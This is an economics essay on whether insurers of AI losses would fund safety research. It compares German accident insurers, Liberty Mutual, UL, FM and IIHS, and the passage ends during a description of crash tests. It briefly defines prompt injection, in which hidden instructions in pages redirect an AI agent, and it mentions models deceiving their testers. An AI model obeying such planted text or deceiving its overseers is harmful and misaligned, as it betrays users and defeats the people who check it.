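# Would insurers that carry AI losses pay for alignment and safety research?

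## When an insurer gains from paying for safety research

Some insurers have paid for research into making accidents rarer. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. Other insurers, faced with a dangerous new technology, did no research and refused to cover it. Insurers now face the same choice with artificial intelligence, because businesses that build or use AI systems want insurers to cover part of the cost when those systems cause harm.

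Safety research includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It also includes methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Much of this work is a public good, because once one laboratory publishes a better method, its competitors can use it for free. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, warns that legal liability alone does not solve this problem. Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but nobody pays the developer for harm that its published research prevents elsewhere. An insurer that covers many firms might pay for such research, since it would save on claims from all of them.

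### How insurers earn money and limit what they pay

An insurer collects a premium from every policyholder and pays the losses of the few who have an accident. Suppose 1,000 businesses each run a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per business. An insurer that charges each business $14,000 takes in $14 million and expects to pay out about $10 million, which leaves $4 million for staff, commissions and profit. The loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned, is about 71% here. The insurer also earns interest on the premiums until claims are due, as Cummins and Weiss (1992) described for car insurance.

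Policyholders put up with paying more than their expected loss because they are risk-averse, as Abraham (2015), in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation*, explains: they prefer a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin. Large companies have less need of that protection. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that many buy insurance anyway, partly for the inspections and claims handling that come with it. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.)

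This arithmetic assumes the accidents are unrelated. If a flaw in one widely used AI model caused accidents at all 1,000 businesses in the same week, claims would total $1 billion, against $14 million in premiums. Insurers have to hold expensive capital against such correlated losses.

Liability insurance pays the compensation a policyholder owes to other people, and usually the lawyers who contest their claims. If a pharmacy's AI assistant recommends the wrong dose and a customer sues, the pharmacy's liability insurer handles the suit. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of civil wrongs, so liability law largely determines which harms cost an insurer money.

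Insurers limit their losses in several ways. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the policyholder. An exclusion removes a kind of loss altogether. War is a common exclusion, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI. If a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced, which insurers call silent cover. Affirmative cover explicitly includes the risk. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. For example, an insurer that sells a policy with a $100 million limit might keep the first $20 million of any loss and pay another company to take the rest.

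### Loss control and upstream research

A business that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers counter it with deductibles, inspections and required safeguards. This is called loss control, an insurer's effort to reduce claims from its own clients. Trout suggests that an AI insurer might refuse to cover a company's AI agent until the company installs protections against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The insurer knows which client has become safer, and it pays that client's claims.

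Upstream research, such as an interpretability method that reveals when a model is deceiving its testers, makes a technology safer for everyone who uses it. Once the method is published, any developer could use it, including those covered by other insurers and those with no insurance. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators, with loss prevention services listed separately from research and education. This distinction matters because writers on AI insurance often cite an insurer's success at inspecting clients as a reason to expect it to fund research.

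### The funding condition

Suppose a research project costs C. It would cut the insured losses of a market, which run at L per year, by a fraction r, and the effect would last T years. Across all insurers together the saving is r × L × T. One insurer with a share s of the market receives only that share of the saving, and it keeps only a fraction k even of that, because competitors whose claims have also fallen will lower their premiums and force it to follow. The insurer gains from paying for the project if

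**s × k × r × L × T > C**

In a market with insured losses of $1 billion a year, a $50 million project that cuts those losses by 5% for five years saves $250 million in total. Assume k is 0.4, as it would be if premiums stayed the same for two years and then fell by the whole saving for the remaining three.

| Who pays for the research | s | k | Saving kept | After the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
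| One competitor with a tenth of the market | 0.1 | 0.4 | $10 million | −$40 million |
| All competitors together | 1 | 0.4 | $100 million | +$50 million |
| A mutual covering the whole market | 1 | 1 | $250 million | +$200 million |

Although the research saves five times what it costs, the lone competitor still declines to pay for it. To break even, it would need half the market, or its current share of a market five times as large. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, has a k of 1 because a premium cut only moves money from the company to its owners.

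Under joint funding, a competitor can benefit without paying, which the table doesn't show. If ten equal competitors split the bill, each pays $5 million and keeps $10 million. If one stays out while the other nine go ahead, it keeps the $10 million and pays nothing. Competitors who want to fund research together therefore need a way to hold one another to paying, such as membership rules or a legal duty.

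Economic theory supports the idea that a single insurer for a whole market would do better. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, models policyholders whose precautions also protect their neighbours. On their own, they take too few precautions because each ignores the benefit to neighbours. A monopoly insurer, which pays for everyone's losses, can set premiums that lead policyholders to take the socially best amount of precaution. Hofmann studies precautions, not research, but the same mechanism applies to research because a monopoly insurer has no rivals that would benefit from the work it funds. Trout also points to empirical work, including a study of public housing insurers in Switzerland, that found monopoly insurers invested more in reducing losses than competing ones did.

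Because research can fail, r has to be an average over success and failure. If the project in the example had only a one-in-five chance of working, r would drop from 5% to 1% and even the mutual would only break even. Timing matters just as much, because work on AI systems that no policyholder yet sells or uses cannot lower claims within the T years. Trout therefore doubts that insurers would fund wholly new ways of building general AI.

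### Harm that no insurer pays for

L includes only what insurers pay, which can be far less than the harm done. For example, a developer might have a $100 million policy limit and a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. Research that halved the chance of the accident would save the public $10 million a year and the insurer $500,000. Research that halved the damage, say by containing a malfunctioning system sooner, would also save the public $10 million a year but would save the insurer nothing, because $1 billion of damage would still exceed the $100 million limit.

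An essay in Noema argues that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and that the developer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that point. So when the damage is greatest, neither the developer nor its insurer gains financially from reducing it.

If the insurer excludes such accidents, even the $500,000 disappears. Rewriting a policy at renewal costs very little next to a research programme, and Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophic AI risks wherever the law lets them. Insurers can also avoid paying for harms that take a long time to appear. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when some of the firms responsible no longer existed. Many policies are now "claims-made", meaning the insurer pays only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Under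 such a policy, a harm that takes fifteen years to appear adds nothing to today's L.

Other harms never become claims. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, objected to the report's suggestion that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear their own costs. A company that owes nothing for a harm has no liability to insure. There is also no claim when the damage is spread so thinly that no one sues, when nobody can trace it to a particular model, or when a catastrophe leaves no one to bring a case. And a company can't buy cover for harm it does on purpose. These gaps are largest for the extreme accidents that much alignment research aims to prevent, so a project can be very valuable to the public and still have an r close to zero for every insurer in the market.

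### The dispute over insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether insurance makes the world safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can regulate risky conduct, sometimes better than the state. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they write that insurers know more about what causes losses than most of their customers do and, unlike public officials, have their own money at stake. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains whenever an accident is avoided. Competition also encourages prevention, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

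Ben-Shahar and Logue also think that insurers can deal with spillovers, where one party's precautions benefit others. Their example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too, but owners cannot charge their neighbours for that benefit, so too few buy one. An insurer with many customers in the area gains from the general drop in theft, and insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who installed the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue include research in their list of insurers' methods, citing crash tests and fire codes.

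Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that this hope goes too far. Part of their case is that insurance makes people less careful, so an insurer that inspects its clients and presses them to take precautions may only be undoing damage that its own product caused. According to Trout, they even treat deductibles as a gap in coverage rather than a safety tool.

The rest of their case bears more directly on research. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a competitor, which can charge a lower premium because it didn't share the expense. The safer client may also stop buying insurance. Fire prevention also protects the building next door, which another company may insure. These are reasons to expect a low k and a low s in the funding condition. They limit the LoJack example but don't contradict it, since an insurer gets most of the deterrent effect if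 it covers most of the cars in a city, but not if it covers a twentieth of them.

The evidence Trout has gathered on loss control is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, while another study of car insurance found strong signs of moral hazard. Pollution insurance seems to have made oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks less likely, but it seems to have done little good, and sometimes some harm, where pollution was small and frequent. None of this evidence covers whether insurers pay for research or what the research achieves.

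The two sides disagree less about research than about regulation in general. The crash tests and fire codes that Ben-Shahar and Logue cite came from insurers acting jointly, with an s near 1. The sceptics accept that mutuals and specialised insurers try harder to prevent losses than general commercial ones, but they remain unconvinced about AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that lead AI firms to reduce their risks.

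### Why an insurer might want risk to persist

Avraham and Porat make a harsher criticism than Abraham and Schwarcz do. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, they argue that each insurer wants fewer claims from its current customers, but that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping society somewhat more dangerous than it should be, because nobody would buy fire insurance if there were no fires.

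Suppose that insurers in the worked example normally charge $1.40 for every $1 of expected claims. At $1 billion of claims a year, they have $400 million for expenses and profit. After research cuts claims by 5% and competition brings premiums down to match, they have $380 million. The competitors who jointly funded the project still gain $100 million in the first two years, but then have $20 million a year less for three years. This reduces their total gain to $40 million, which no longer covers the $50 million cost. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because insurers in a smaller market also need fewer staff and pay less in commissions.

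Avraham and Porat's evidence is suggestive at best. They report forecasts that self-driving cars will prevent 90% of fatal crashes and shrink car insurance by 60% by 2050, and they note that insurers and groups they fund have asked American regulators for stricter rules on such cars. But a road safety group might well ask for more data before driverless cars go on sale, regardless of the effect on premiums. Avraham and Porat grant that other explanations are possible, and they decline to judge whether insurers raise risks on purpose.

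Trout collects most of the answers to this worry. Cheaper cover attracts new customers; in the example, about 5% more business would restore the lost margin. Insurers profit from a fall in losses they can foresee, because premiums take time to follow. Steadier losses also let them hold less capital. Where the law requires firms to buy insurance, customers cannot stop buying it once they become safer. Avraham and Porat themselves make exceptions for mutuals and for extreme correlated losses, which can bankrupt the insurer. The second exception is encouraging for AI only if insurers cover such losses.

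### Cutting claims without cutting harm

A liability insurer pays when its client is legally responsible, so it can save money by preventing accidents or by defeating the claims that follow. Defeating claims is often the better investment. The competitor with a tenth of the market pays $100 million in claims a year. If it spends $5 million a year on better lawyers who reduce those payments by a tenth, it saves $10 million in claims. Its rivals' claims do not fall, so they have no savings to use to undercut its premiums. The same company would have lost $40 million on the research project.

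Avraham and Porat describe several practices of this sort. Insurance executives have supported programmes that train doctors to apologise after an error, and laws that keep the apology out of court. Hospitals' payments to victims fell by 60% as a result, although an apology does not undo the injury. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination suits have concentrated on making claims easier to defend against. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on AI insurance, reports that cyber insurers and their clients have concealed the findings of investigations for fear that they would be used as proof of negligence. This prevents others from learning from the accident. The paper predicts the same with AI unless the law requires disclosure.

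Negligence law can give an insurer a reason to oppose safety research. Under negligence, a firm owes compensation only if it was careless, and courts tend to judge that by comparing its conduct with the usual practice in its industry. A study that demonstrates a better safeguard can raise the standard that every firm must meet. Under the funding condition, an insurer with a monopoly has the most to gain from research, but Trout points out that it might prefer the standard to stay low, because a higher one would expose its other clients to more claims. His argument is theoretical, and he names circumstances that could outweigh this preference, such as very high or very volatile losses.

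Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, which leaves less to dispute in court. The longest experience with such a rule comes from workers' compensation, which every American state has. The employer's insurer pays an injured worker regardless of fault, and Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that this system reduces injuries more effectively than lawsuits over fault or direct government regulation. Trout partly credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers for the halving of American injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but factories also replaced much of their machinery in those years, and the figure does not separate the two effects.

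## German accident insurance: prevention research required by law

Germany has required employers to insure their workers against accidents since 1884. As in American workers' compensation, the insurer pays regardless of fault, and an injured worker can rarely sue the employer. German law also requires the insurers to prevent accidents and to help research occupational disease, and they run their own laboratories for this work.

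### One insurer for each industry

A German company must join the statutory accident insurer for its industry, a public body that pays for work accidents and occupational disease. Nine of these insurers cover private business, and others cover public employees, schoolchildren and students. Their national association is the DGUV (German Social Accident Insurance). DGUV (2026) counted 3.5 million employers in 2024, with the equivalent of 43.7 million full-time jobs.

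Employers pay all the contributions. Each year the insurers for private business add up their spending, subtract their other income, and divide the rest among their members. As iwd's *Safety first* (2019) explains, a firm's bill depends on its industry's risks and its own, so a roofer pays more per euro of wages than a bank. In 2024 private employers paid €14.3 billion, or €1.09 for every €100 of wages, down from €1.46 in 1995. Public employers paid another €2.0 billion.

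Employers share control of the insurers with employees, whose representatives hold half the seats on the governing bodies. The federal labour ministry (BMAS) describes this arrangement in *Prävention von Berufskrankheiten* (2019), a reply to questions from the Left party in parliament.

Such an insurer meets the funding condition far more easily than a competing one, because it carries every insured loss in its industry and has no rivals. It also cannot end a policy to avoid paying for harms that develop slowly. The insurers paid €12.3 billion in benefits in 2024. About half of that went to pensions, and 676,000 pensions were being paid at the end of the year. The average pension for an injured or sick worker was €7,892 a year, so preventing one injury that would have led to 30 years of payments saves about €237,000, before any pension increases.

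### The two legal duties

Book VII of the Social Code, the statute that governs accident insurance, requires the insurers to prevent accidents, occupational diseases and other work-related health hazards "by all appropriate means" and to investigate the causes of such hazards. DGUV's research policy statement, *Positionspapier für die Forschung der Träger der gesetzlichen Unfallversicherung* (2018), identifies these duties as the legal basis for its prevention research.

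Section 9(8) separately requires the insurers to help produce new medical knowledge about occupational disease, through their own studies or by taking part in other people's, especially knowledge that could change the law on which diseases count. An insurer normally pays only for diseases on an official list. To add a disease, the government needs medical evidence that a workplace exposure causes it, and that some group of workers faces that exposure far more than the general population does. If nobody does the research, the disease stays off the list and the insurers generally pay nothing for it.

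An insurer that cared only about its costs might therefore prefer not to research diseases caused by work. Section 9(8) requires this research anyway, and the results can be expensive. In April 2025 the government added three diseases to the list, which now has 85 entries. The additions include chronic bronchitis from years of breathing quartz dust and shoulder tendon damage from long and heavy strain.

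### How much goes to research

The DGUV has three institutes. The Institute for Occupational Safety (IFA) near Bonn does technical work, such as measuring dust and noise and testing machines and protective equipment. The Institute for Prevention and Occupational Medicine (IPA) in Bochum, which belongs to the city's university, studies how work makes people ill. The Institute for Work and Health (IAG) in Dresden mostly trains safety staff and puts research findings into usable form. DGUV's November 2025 leaflet *Forschen. Lernen. Schützen* lists it as the DGUV Akademie. A research fund pays for outside projects, mainly where the institutes lack the skills or capacity. Individual insurers also pay for studies of their own industries.

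According to a breakdown BMAS published for 2018, IFA spent €18.5 million, IPA €11.6 million, the research fund €1.2 million and IAG €58,000. The total of €31.4 million was 0.3% of the benefits the insurers paid that year. This is only a rough measure of research spending. The DGUV reported it as spending on preventing work-related illness, so it may leave out research on accidents, and it may also include some of the institutes' testing and advice.

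| | Year | € million | Share of that year's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | 2024 | 12,298 | 100% |
| All prevention, including inspections and training | 2024 | 1,496 | 12.2% |
| Three institutes and research fund, work-related illness | 2018 | 31.4 | 0.3% |
| Research projects on occupational disease | 2024 | 5.6 | 0.05% |

According to Dornbach's *Bericht über die Prüfung der Jahresrechnung zum 31. Dezember 2025*, an auditor's report, the DGUV spent €261.5 million in 2025, including salaries and buildings. The association's central spending on research was therefore at most about 2% of benefits.

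The last row of the table comes from DGUV's *Forschung zu Berufskrankheiten*, an annual report that the law has required since 2021. The insurers carried out or funded 131 projects on occupational disease in 2024, and those diseases cost them nearly €1.9 billion. According to the 2023 edition, they spent €12.6 million on 114 projects that year, more than twice what they spent on research in 2024. The drop may partly reflect when bills fell due, since the listed projects' total lifetime budgets rose from €81 million to €101 million. But the insurers also finished 50 projects in 2024 and started only 21.

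Section 9(8) sets no minimum amount, so a board can cut research deeply without breaking the law. In an IPA Aktuell interview, *Prävention braucht Forschung* (2026), the DGUV's chief executive Stephan Fasshauer promised that research would keep its standing as money gets tighter. He also wanted it to meet practical needs and make more use of data the insurers already have.

### From an insurer's question to a rule

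Insurers commission or initiate at least 80% of the institutes' projects, according to DGUV's June 2024 strategy paper, *Strategische Ausrichtung der Institute der Deutschen Gesetzlichen Unfallversicherung*. The requests come mainly from the insurers' managing directors and heads of prevention, and from the heads of DGUV's expert committees. The insurers set priorities based on current accidents and diseases, their severity and later costs, and new technology. The institutes avoid fixed five-year plans so that they can take up new questions quickly. Before a project starts, the institute and the client discuss how the results will reach workplaces.

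Work on sunscreen shows how research can lead to a certification standard. Skin cancer from sunlight is among the diseases the insurers recognise most often, and outdoor workers need a sunscreen that withstands sweat and lasts a full shift. In February 2022 IFA began developing ways to test and certify sunscreens for use at work. That project ended in December 2024 and cost €456,000. A second project began the same month, with a budget of €142,000 and a year to turn the test procedures into a formal standard for DGUV Test, the association's certification system. Employers can then buy a certified product without judging the chemistry themselves. Together, the two projects cost less than the lifetime pensions of three injured workers at the average rate.

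Other research detects side effects of safety measures. Germany still has to dispose of munitions from the Second World War, and new methods of dismantling them have reduced the danger of explosion. Fasshauer reports that the same methods cause workers to absorb more TNT, a suspected carcinogen. A company paid only to prevent explosions might never have checked for this, but IPA can detect it by testing the workers, and the insurers can use the results to design further protection.

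The insurers also pay firms to adopt safer equipment. ASU's *Meldungen* (2025), a news page in an occupational medicine journal, reports that the construction insurer extended its subsidies in July 2025 to items such as dust separators and exoskeletons, which are frames worn on the body to support heavy work. IFA had been studying since 2023 whether exoskeletons help building workers and whether the workers accept them.

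Much of the output is upstream research in the full sense, because anyone can use it. IFA's free databases cover the handling of hazardous chemicals, exposure limits from 29 countries and the explosion risk of more than 7,000 dust samples. Its newsletters on two software tools for machine safety reach up to 100,000 people worldwide. German employers pay for all this, and foreign firms benefit without contributing. The insurers can accept this because they keep all the savings the research produces in Germany.

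Almost all of this research is applied, and it addresses hazards that have reached workplaces or soon will. IFA has built up research capacity on trustworthy AI and the security of industrial computer systems for the same reason. The rule that insurers initiate most projects keeps the work useful to them, but it leaves little room for research on hazards that no member company faces yet.

### Did research reduce accidents?

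German workplaces had 46.6 reportable accidents per 1,000 full-time jobs in 1995 and 17.3 in 2024, a fall of 63%. An accident is reportable if it kills someone or keeps them off work for more than three days. Deaths in accidents at work fell from 1,326 to 345 over the same period.

The movement of jobs from dangerous industries to safer ones explains none of the fall in accident rates since 2010, at least between the nine groups of industries covered by Germany's insurers for private business. According to DGUV's figures, the accident rate across these nine insurers fell from 26.6 in 2010 to 20.2 in 2024. If each insurer had kept its 2010 share of the workforce while its own accident rate changed as it actually did, the overall rate in 2024 would have been 19.7, slightly lower than the real figure. Work may still have become safer within each group because the jobs changed, for example if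 a car factory bought welding robots and hired programmers. A change in how companies report working hours also makes the figures from 2018 onwards hard to compare with earlier ones.

Between 2010 and 2024 the rate fell by 34% in construction but by only 8% in health and welfare services. The same law applies to both industries and the same institutes serve them, so something specific to each industry must account for much of the difference.

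Research is a small part of what the insurers do to prevent accidents. The €31.4 million for research in 2018 was under 3% of their prevention spending that year. In 2024 they made 478,000 inspections, found 1.2 million safety defects and trained 396,000 people. The DGUV believes employers spend many times more on safety than the insurers do. European rules on machine safety also changed over the period. Research and regulation are hard to separate even in principle, because IFA's staff sit on more than 200 committees, including ones that write technical standards. If a laboratory finding leads to a stricter standard, both deserve some credit for any resulting fall in accidents.

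Nobody can therefore reliably estimate the percentage that research contributed. But research could save the insurers more than it costs even if its contribution were small. A lasting 1% cut in spending on benefits would save €123 million a year at 2024 levels, about four times what the institutes and the fund spent in 2018.

### Should an insurer study the diseases it pays for?

The main criticism is that the insurers have a financial interest in what the research finds. In 2019 the Left party raised this charge with the government, citing Hans-Jürgen Urban, a board member of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Urban argued that employers want few diseases recognised and low benefits because they alone pay for accident insurance. He also accused lawmakers of deliberately making recognition difficult.

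BMAS rejected this, pointing out that employees' representatives have half the votes on the boards and also sit on the committees that decide on pensions and objections. The ministry defended the hurdles as necessary to show that a disease comes from work. A government panel of medical experts recommends additions to the official list and the government decides, so the insurers do not control the list. DGUV commits its researchers to work independently and without aiming for a particular result. Outside researchers who take its grants must publish their findings, and DGUV puts their final reports in a public database.

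These safeguards protect decisions about claims better than they protect the choice of research topics. The insurers initiate most projects, and they sit with outside scientists on the committee that steers IPA's research plan. Their institutes also help settle disputes over compensation. IFA measures the physical strain of particular jobs so that insurers can judge whether a worker's job could have caused an injury, and it writes expert opinions for the social courts. A good measurement can support a worker's claim as easily as defeat it, but the worker has no comparable laboratory.

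Few others in Germany fund this research. From 2009 to 2018 the insurers spent €102 million on their own research into occupational disease and about €18 million on research by others. Over roughly the same ten years the federal research ministry gave €7.3 million to occupational medicine. A separate federal institute also studies how work affects health, though the labour ministry could not say how much of the institute's budget goes to occupational disease. Taking research away from the insurers would remove the conflict of interest, but most of the research would end unless the state replaced the money. Adding independent funding alongside theirs looks like the better remedy.

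### What a competing insurer did

The American insurer Liberty Mutual ran a research institute in Hopkinton, Massachusetts, from 1954 to 2017, even though it competed with other insurers to sell workers' compensation insurance. The institute's best-known result is a set of tables showing how heavy a load most workers can lift, push or carry. Researchers asked volunteers to adjust the weight of a box until they felt they could keep lifting it all working day without straining themselves. Safety engineers around the world used the tables, including engineers at firms that Liberty Mutual did not insure.

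The institute's long life is good evidence that competing insurers sometimes pay for upstream research. A respected laboratory may also have helped Liberty Mutual win large customers and train its own safety consultants, benefits that rivals could not copy. Its mutual ownership may have helped too. But a mutual that has to compete is in a much weaker position than a German insurer. In the earlier example of a $50 million project that saves the market $250 million, a mutual with a tenth of the market would save $25 million, half of what it spent.

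The closure fits that arithmetic but does not prove it, because companies also shut laboratories to cut costs or because their business has changed. The comparison does show how much depends on the law, since Liberty Mutual was free to stop its research, while the German insurers can shrink theirs but must continue some.

The most hopeful statistic about insurers and safety also comes from America, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout partly credits insurers for this, but the period is a poor test of their effect. Most states had passed their workers' compensation laws before 1926, so the figures don't compare injury rates before and after those laws. The period also includes the Depression, when employers laid off many of their newest and least experienced workers, and the war, when they hired millions of new ones. A convincing test would compare similar firms with different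 insurance over the same years. If insurers did cause much of the fall, they did so mainly through loss control rather than research, since Liberty Mutual didn't open its research institute until 1954.

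## Fire and car insurers: laboratories paid for jointly by competitors

Liberty Mutual paid for its research institute by itself. Other American insurers have shared the cost of laboratories with their competitors, starting with fire insurers in the 1890s, and no law required them to.

### Electric wiring and Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866 to investigate hazards together. (An underwriter decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price.) They later faced a hazard with almost no history of losses, electric lighting. In 1893 the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago lit its grounds with about 160,000 bulbs. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire.

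Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago the next year. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, it had two employees, $350 worth of equipment and a room above a fire patrol station. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* lists the laboratory's backers as two associations of insurers, the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association. Merrill's first test was of an asbestos insulation paper whose manufacturer claimed it would neither burn nor absorb moisture.

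Testing made up for missing loss data, because an insurer that had never paid for a fire caused by a particular switch could still find out whether the switch overheated.

The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901 and soon tested far more than wiring. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), an admiring book to which UL held the copyright, describes many of the tests. Engineers set fire to cotton waste soaked in gasoline, and a one-quart extinguisher had to put it out unaided. They heated safes in a furnace and then dropped them. To test building columns, they built a furnace with a hydraulic ram that pressed down on the hot column with the weight of many storeys.

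A manufacturer that wanted the UL label first sent in a sample. If it passed, a council of 22 outside experts reviewed the report on it. Inspectors then visited the factory, every day if necessary, and labelled only the goods that matched the approved sample. In a 1914 speech reprinted in Schulte's (2012) *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill said that his inspectors covered about 1,000 factories and had used 40 million labels in the previous year. For some products, they also retested items after months or years of use. Merrill thought it was a mistake to judge a product line by one test of a sample, because the factory might later make the product worse.

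The label also helped careful manufacturers. A company that used better insulation risked losing business to a cheaper rival whose wire looked the same. Once the label let buyers and insurers tell the two apart, the better wire was easier to sell, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for testing.

### How manufacturers came to pay

The National Board put about $300,000 into UL. By the 1930s UL was so profitable that it went to court over whether it owed income tax. Judge Minton (1943), in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, found that almost all its income came from manufacturers' fees. The trustees could charge the insurers dues but had never needed to. In 1937 UL made a $183,000 profit and also refunded $81,000 to manufacturers that used its labels. Minton ruled that UL had to pay the tax because it practised "science for the sake of business" and so was neither a charity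 nor a scientific institution.

This was a good bargain for insurers. They had paid to start the laboratory and still controlled it, since 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies. But manufacturers now covered the running costs, and presumably passed them on to their customers. C in the funding condition had fallen to almost nothing, so even a small saving in claims made the work worthwhile.

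A laboratory that depends on fees may be lenient with the companies paying those fees. UL had two protections against this. Manufacturers owed the fee whether or not their product passed, and the trustees' companies paid for the fires that bad products caused. But UL published nothing about failures, so a shopper couldn't tell a product that had failed from one that nobody had submitted.

Fees also pay mainly for tests of products that somebody wants to sell, so broader research needed other arrangements. In 1910 UL joined a group of mutual fire insurers, a federal laboratory and a standards society to study how building columns behave in fires. The study, published in 1919, produced the standard curve that laboratories still use to set a furnace's temperature at each moment of a fire test. In 1937 UL set up a separate research division to study problems of general interest, and gave away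 its bulletins.

### FM: a mutual with its own research campus

FM, until recently called FM Global, insures factories, warehouses and other commercial property, and is owned by its policyholders. It has run a test centre in West Glocester, Rhode Island, since 1967. Insurance Journal's *FM Global Unveils New Technology Center* (2002) reported an expansion costing more than $70 million. Insurance Journal (2019) reported a $16 million laboratory for electrical hazards and gas detectors, with concrete bunkers for explosions. The Conference Board's *Louis Gritzo*, a profile of FM's chief scientist, values the whole campus at $250 million.

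Some of the research covers new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries and electrical failures in data centres. FM uses the results to decide which products to approve and what its engineers recommend to clients (FM, 2026). It has 1,800 engineers and carries out more than 100,000 risk assessments of client sites a year, according to a presentation by Gritzo in *Going Global on Public Safety*. FM therefore uses the research directly in loss control, and a competitor that read a published FM study would still need engineers to apply it.

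In the earlier example, a mutual with a tenth of the market recovered only half the cost of a research project. FM does better partly because it is so large. Insurance Day's *FM pours resources into risk mitigation with new research facility* puts FM's 2024 premiums at just over $11 billion and its loss ratio at 51.5%, which implies claims of very roughly $5 billion a year. Research that permanently cut those claims by 1% would save $50 million a year, enough to cover the value of the campus in five years, though not its running costs.

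FM also tends to keep its customers, most of whom have been with the company for at least 15 years. *Progress Through Partnership* (2026) reports that FM announced $1 billion in membership credits in 2025, with the highest rate for clients of 15 years or more. A client who left would give up a valuable discount, which weakens Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that rivals can poach a client once it is safer.

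Bill Bradshaw, who heads FM's London office, told Insurance Day that the low loss ratio lets the company invest in research. The low ratio is weak evidence that the research lowers losses. FM had planned for a higher ratio that year, 71.6%, so it was partly lucky, and a company known for its demanding engineers probably attracts clients who were already careful.

### IBHS: one laboratory for many property insurers

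Most property insurers are smaller than FM, and many share a laboratory. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS) began in 1977 as an industry committee on property insurance plans and gradually turned to natural hazards. In 2010 it opened a research centre in South Carolina where engineers can expose full-size buildings to high wind, driving rain, hail and wildfire. They look for the part that fails first, then work out an affordable way to strengthen it.

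ProPublica's *Insurance Institute For Business & Home Safety*, a record of the institute's tax filings, shows that it spent $20.2 million in 2023, about twice as much as in 2012. Contributions supplied 93% of its revenue. Its members sell about 76% of American residential property insurance but only 50% of commercial property insurance. The institute has a free-rider problem because insurers that pay nothing can use its findings, and it argues on its website that all property insurers should pay. It added the word "Insurance" to its name in 2011 so that members would get public credit for the work. Insurers that don't contribute have a weaker claim to that credit.

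Through IBHS, insurers also study disasters that cause many losses at once, not only small, independent accidents. One hurricane can damage thousands of insured houses. Insurers could leave the coast, but then they would lose the premiums. Michael Newman of IBHS told the Senate banking committee that the institute wants to make homes "insurable", meaning that insurers would want to cover them because their owners had reduced the risk (Newman 2025).

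### Car insurers turn from drivers to cars

The best-known of these institutes is the car insurers' Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Three trade associations representing more than 500 insurers founded it in 1959 to fund universities and other groups working on road safety. Most road safety work at the time tried to prevent crashes, often by getting people to drive better.

William Haddon, a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief, became president of IIHS in 1969. He wanted to reduce the harm from crashes by any method that worked, including cars that protected people when drivers made mistakes. The institute began to do its own research, and its crash tests in the 1970s showed that fuel tanks could rupture and catch fire in rear-end crashes. New federal rules followed.

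In 1972 the insurers added the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which pools their claims and publishes losses for each model of car. One of its first findings was that small cars cost insurers more in collision claims than large ones, although many people believed small cars were better at avoiding crashes.

IIHS has continued to study driver behavior. Its *Who we are* describes a study of 14 large cities in which red-light cameras cut the rate of fatal crashes caused by running red lights by nearly a quarter. The institutes also report disappointing results, such as HLDI's finding that state bans on texting and hand-held phones did not reduce crashes.

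### How a crash test works

IIHS published its first crash ratings in 1995, three years after it opened a test centre in Virginia. In the original test, a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the barrier crumples somewhat like another car. Only 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the driver's side. This resembles many real head-on crashes, and it is harder on the structure than a full-width hit because one corner absorbs most of the force.

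A dummy in the driver's seat carries sensors that record the forces on its head, neck, chest and legs. Engineers also measure how far the crash pushed the wheel, pedals and dashboard into the driver's space, and use film to check whether the belt and air bag kept the dummy in position. They combine these results into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

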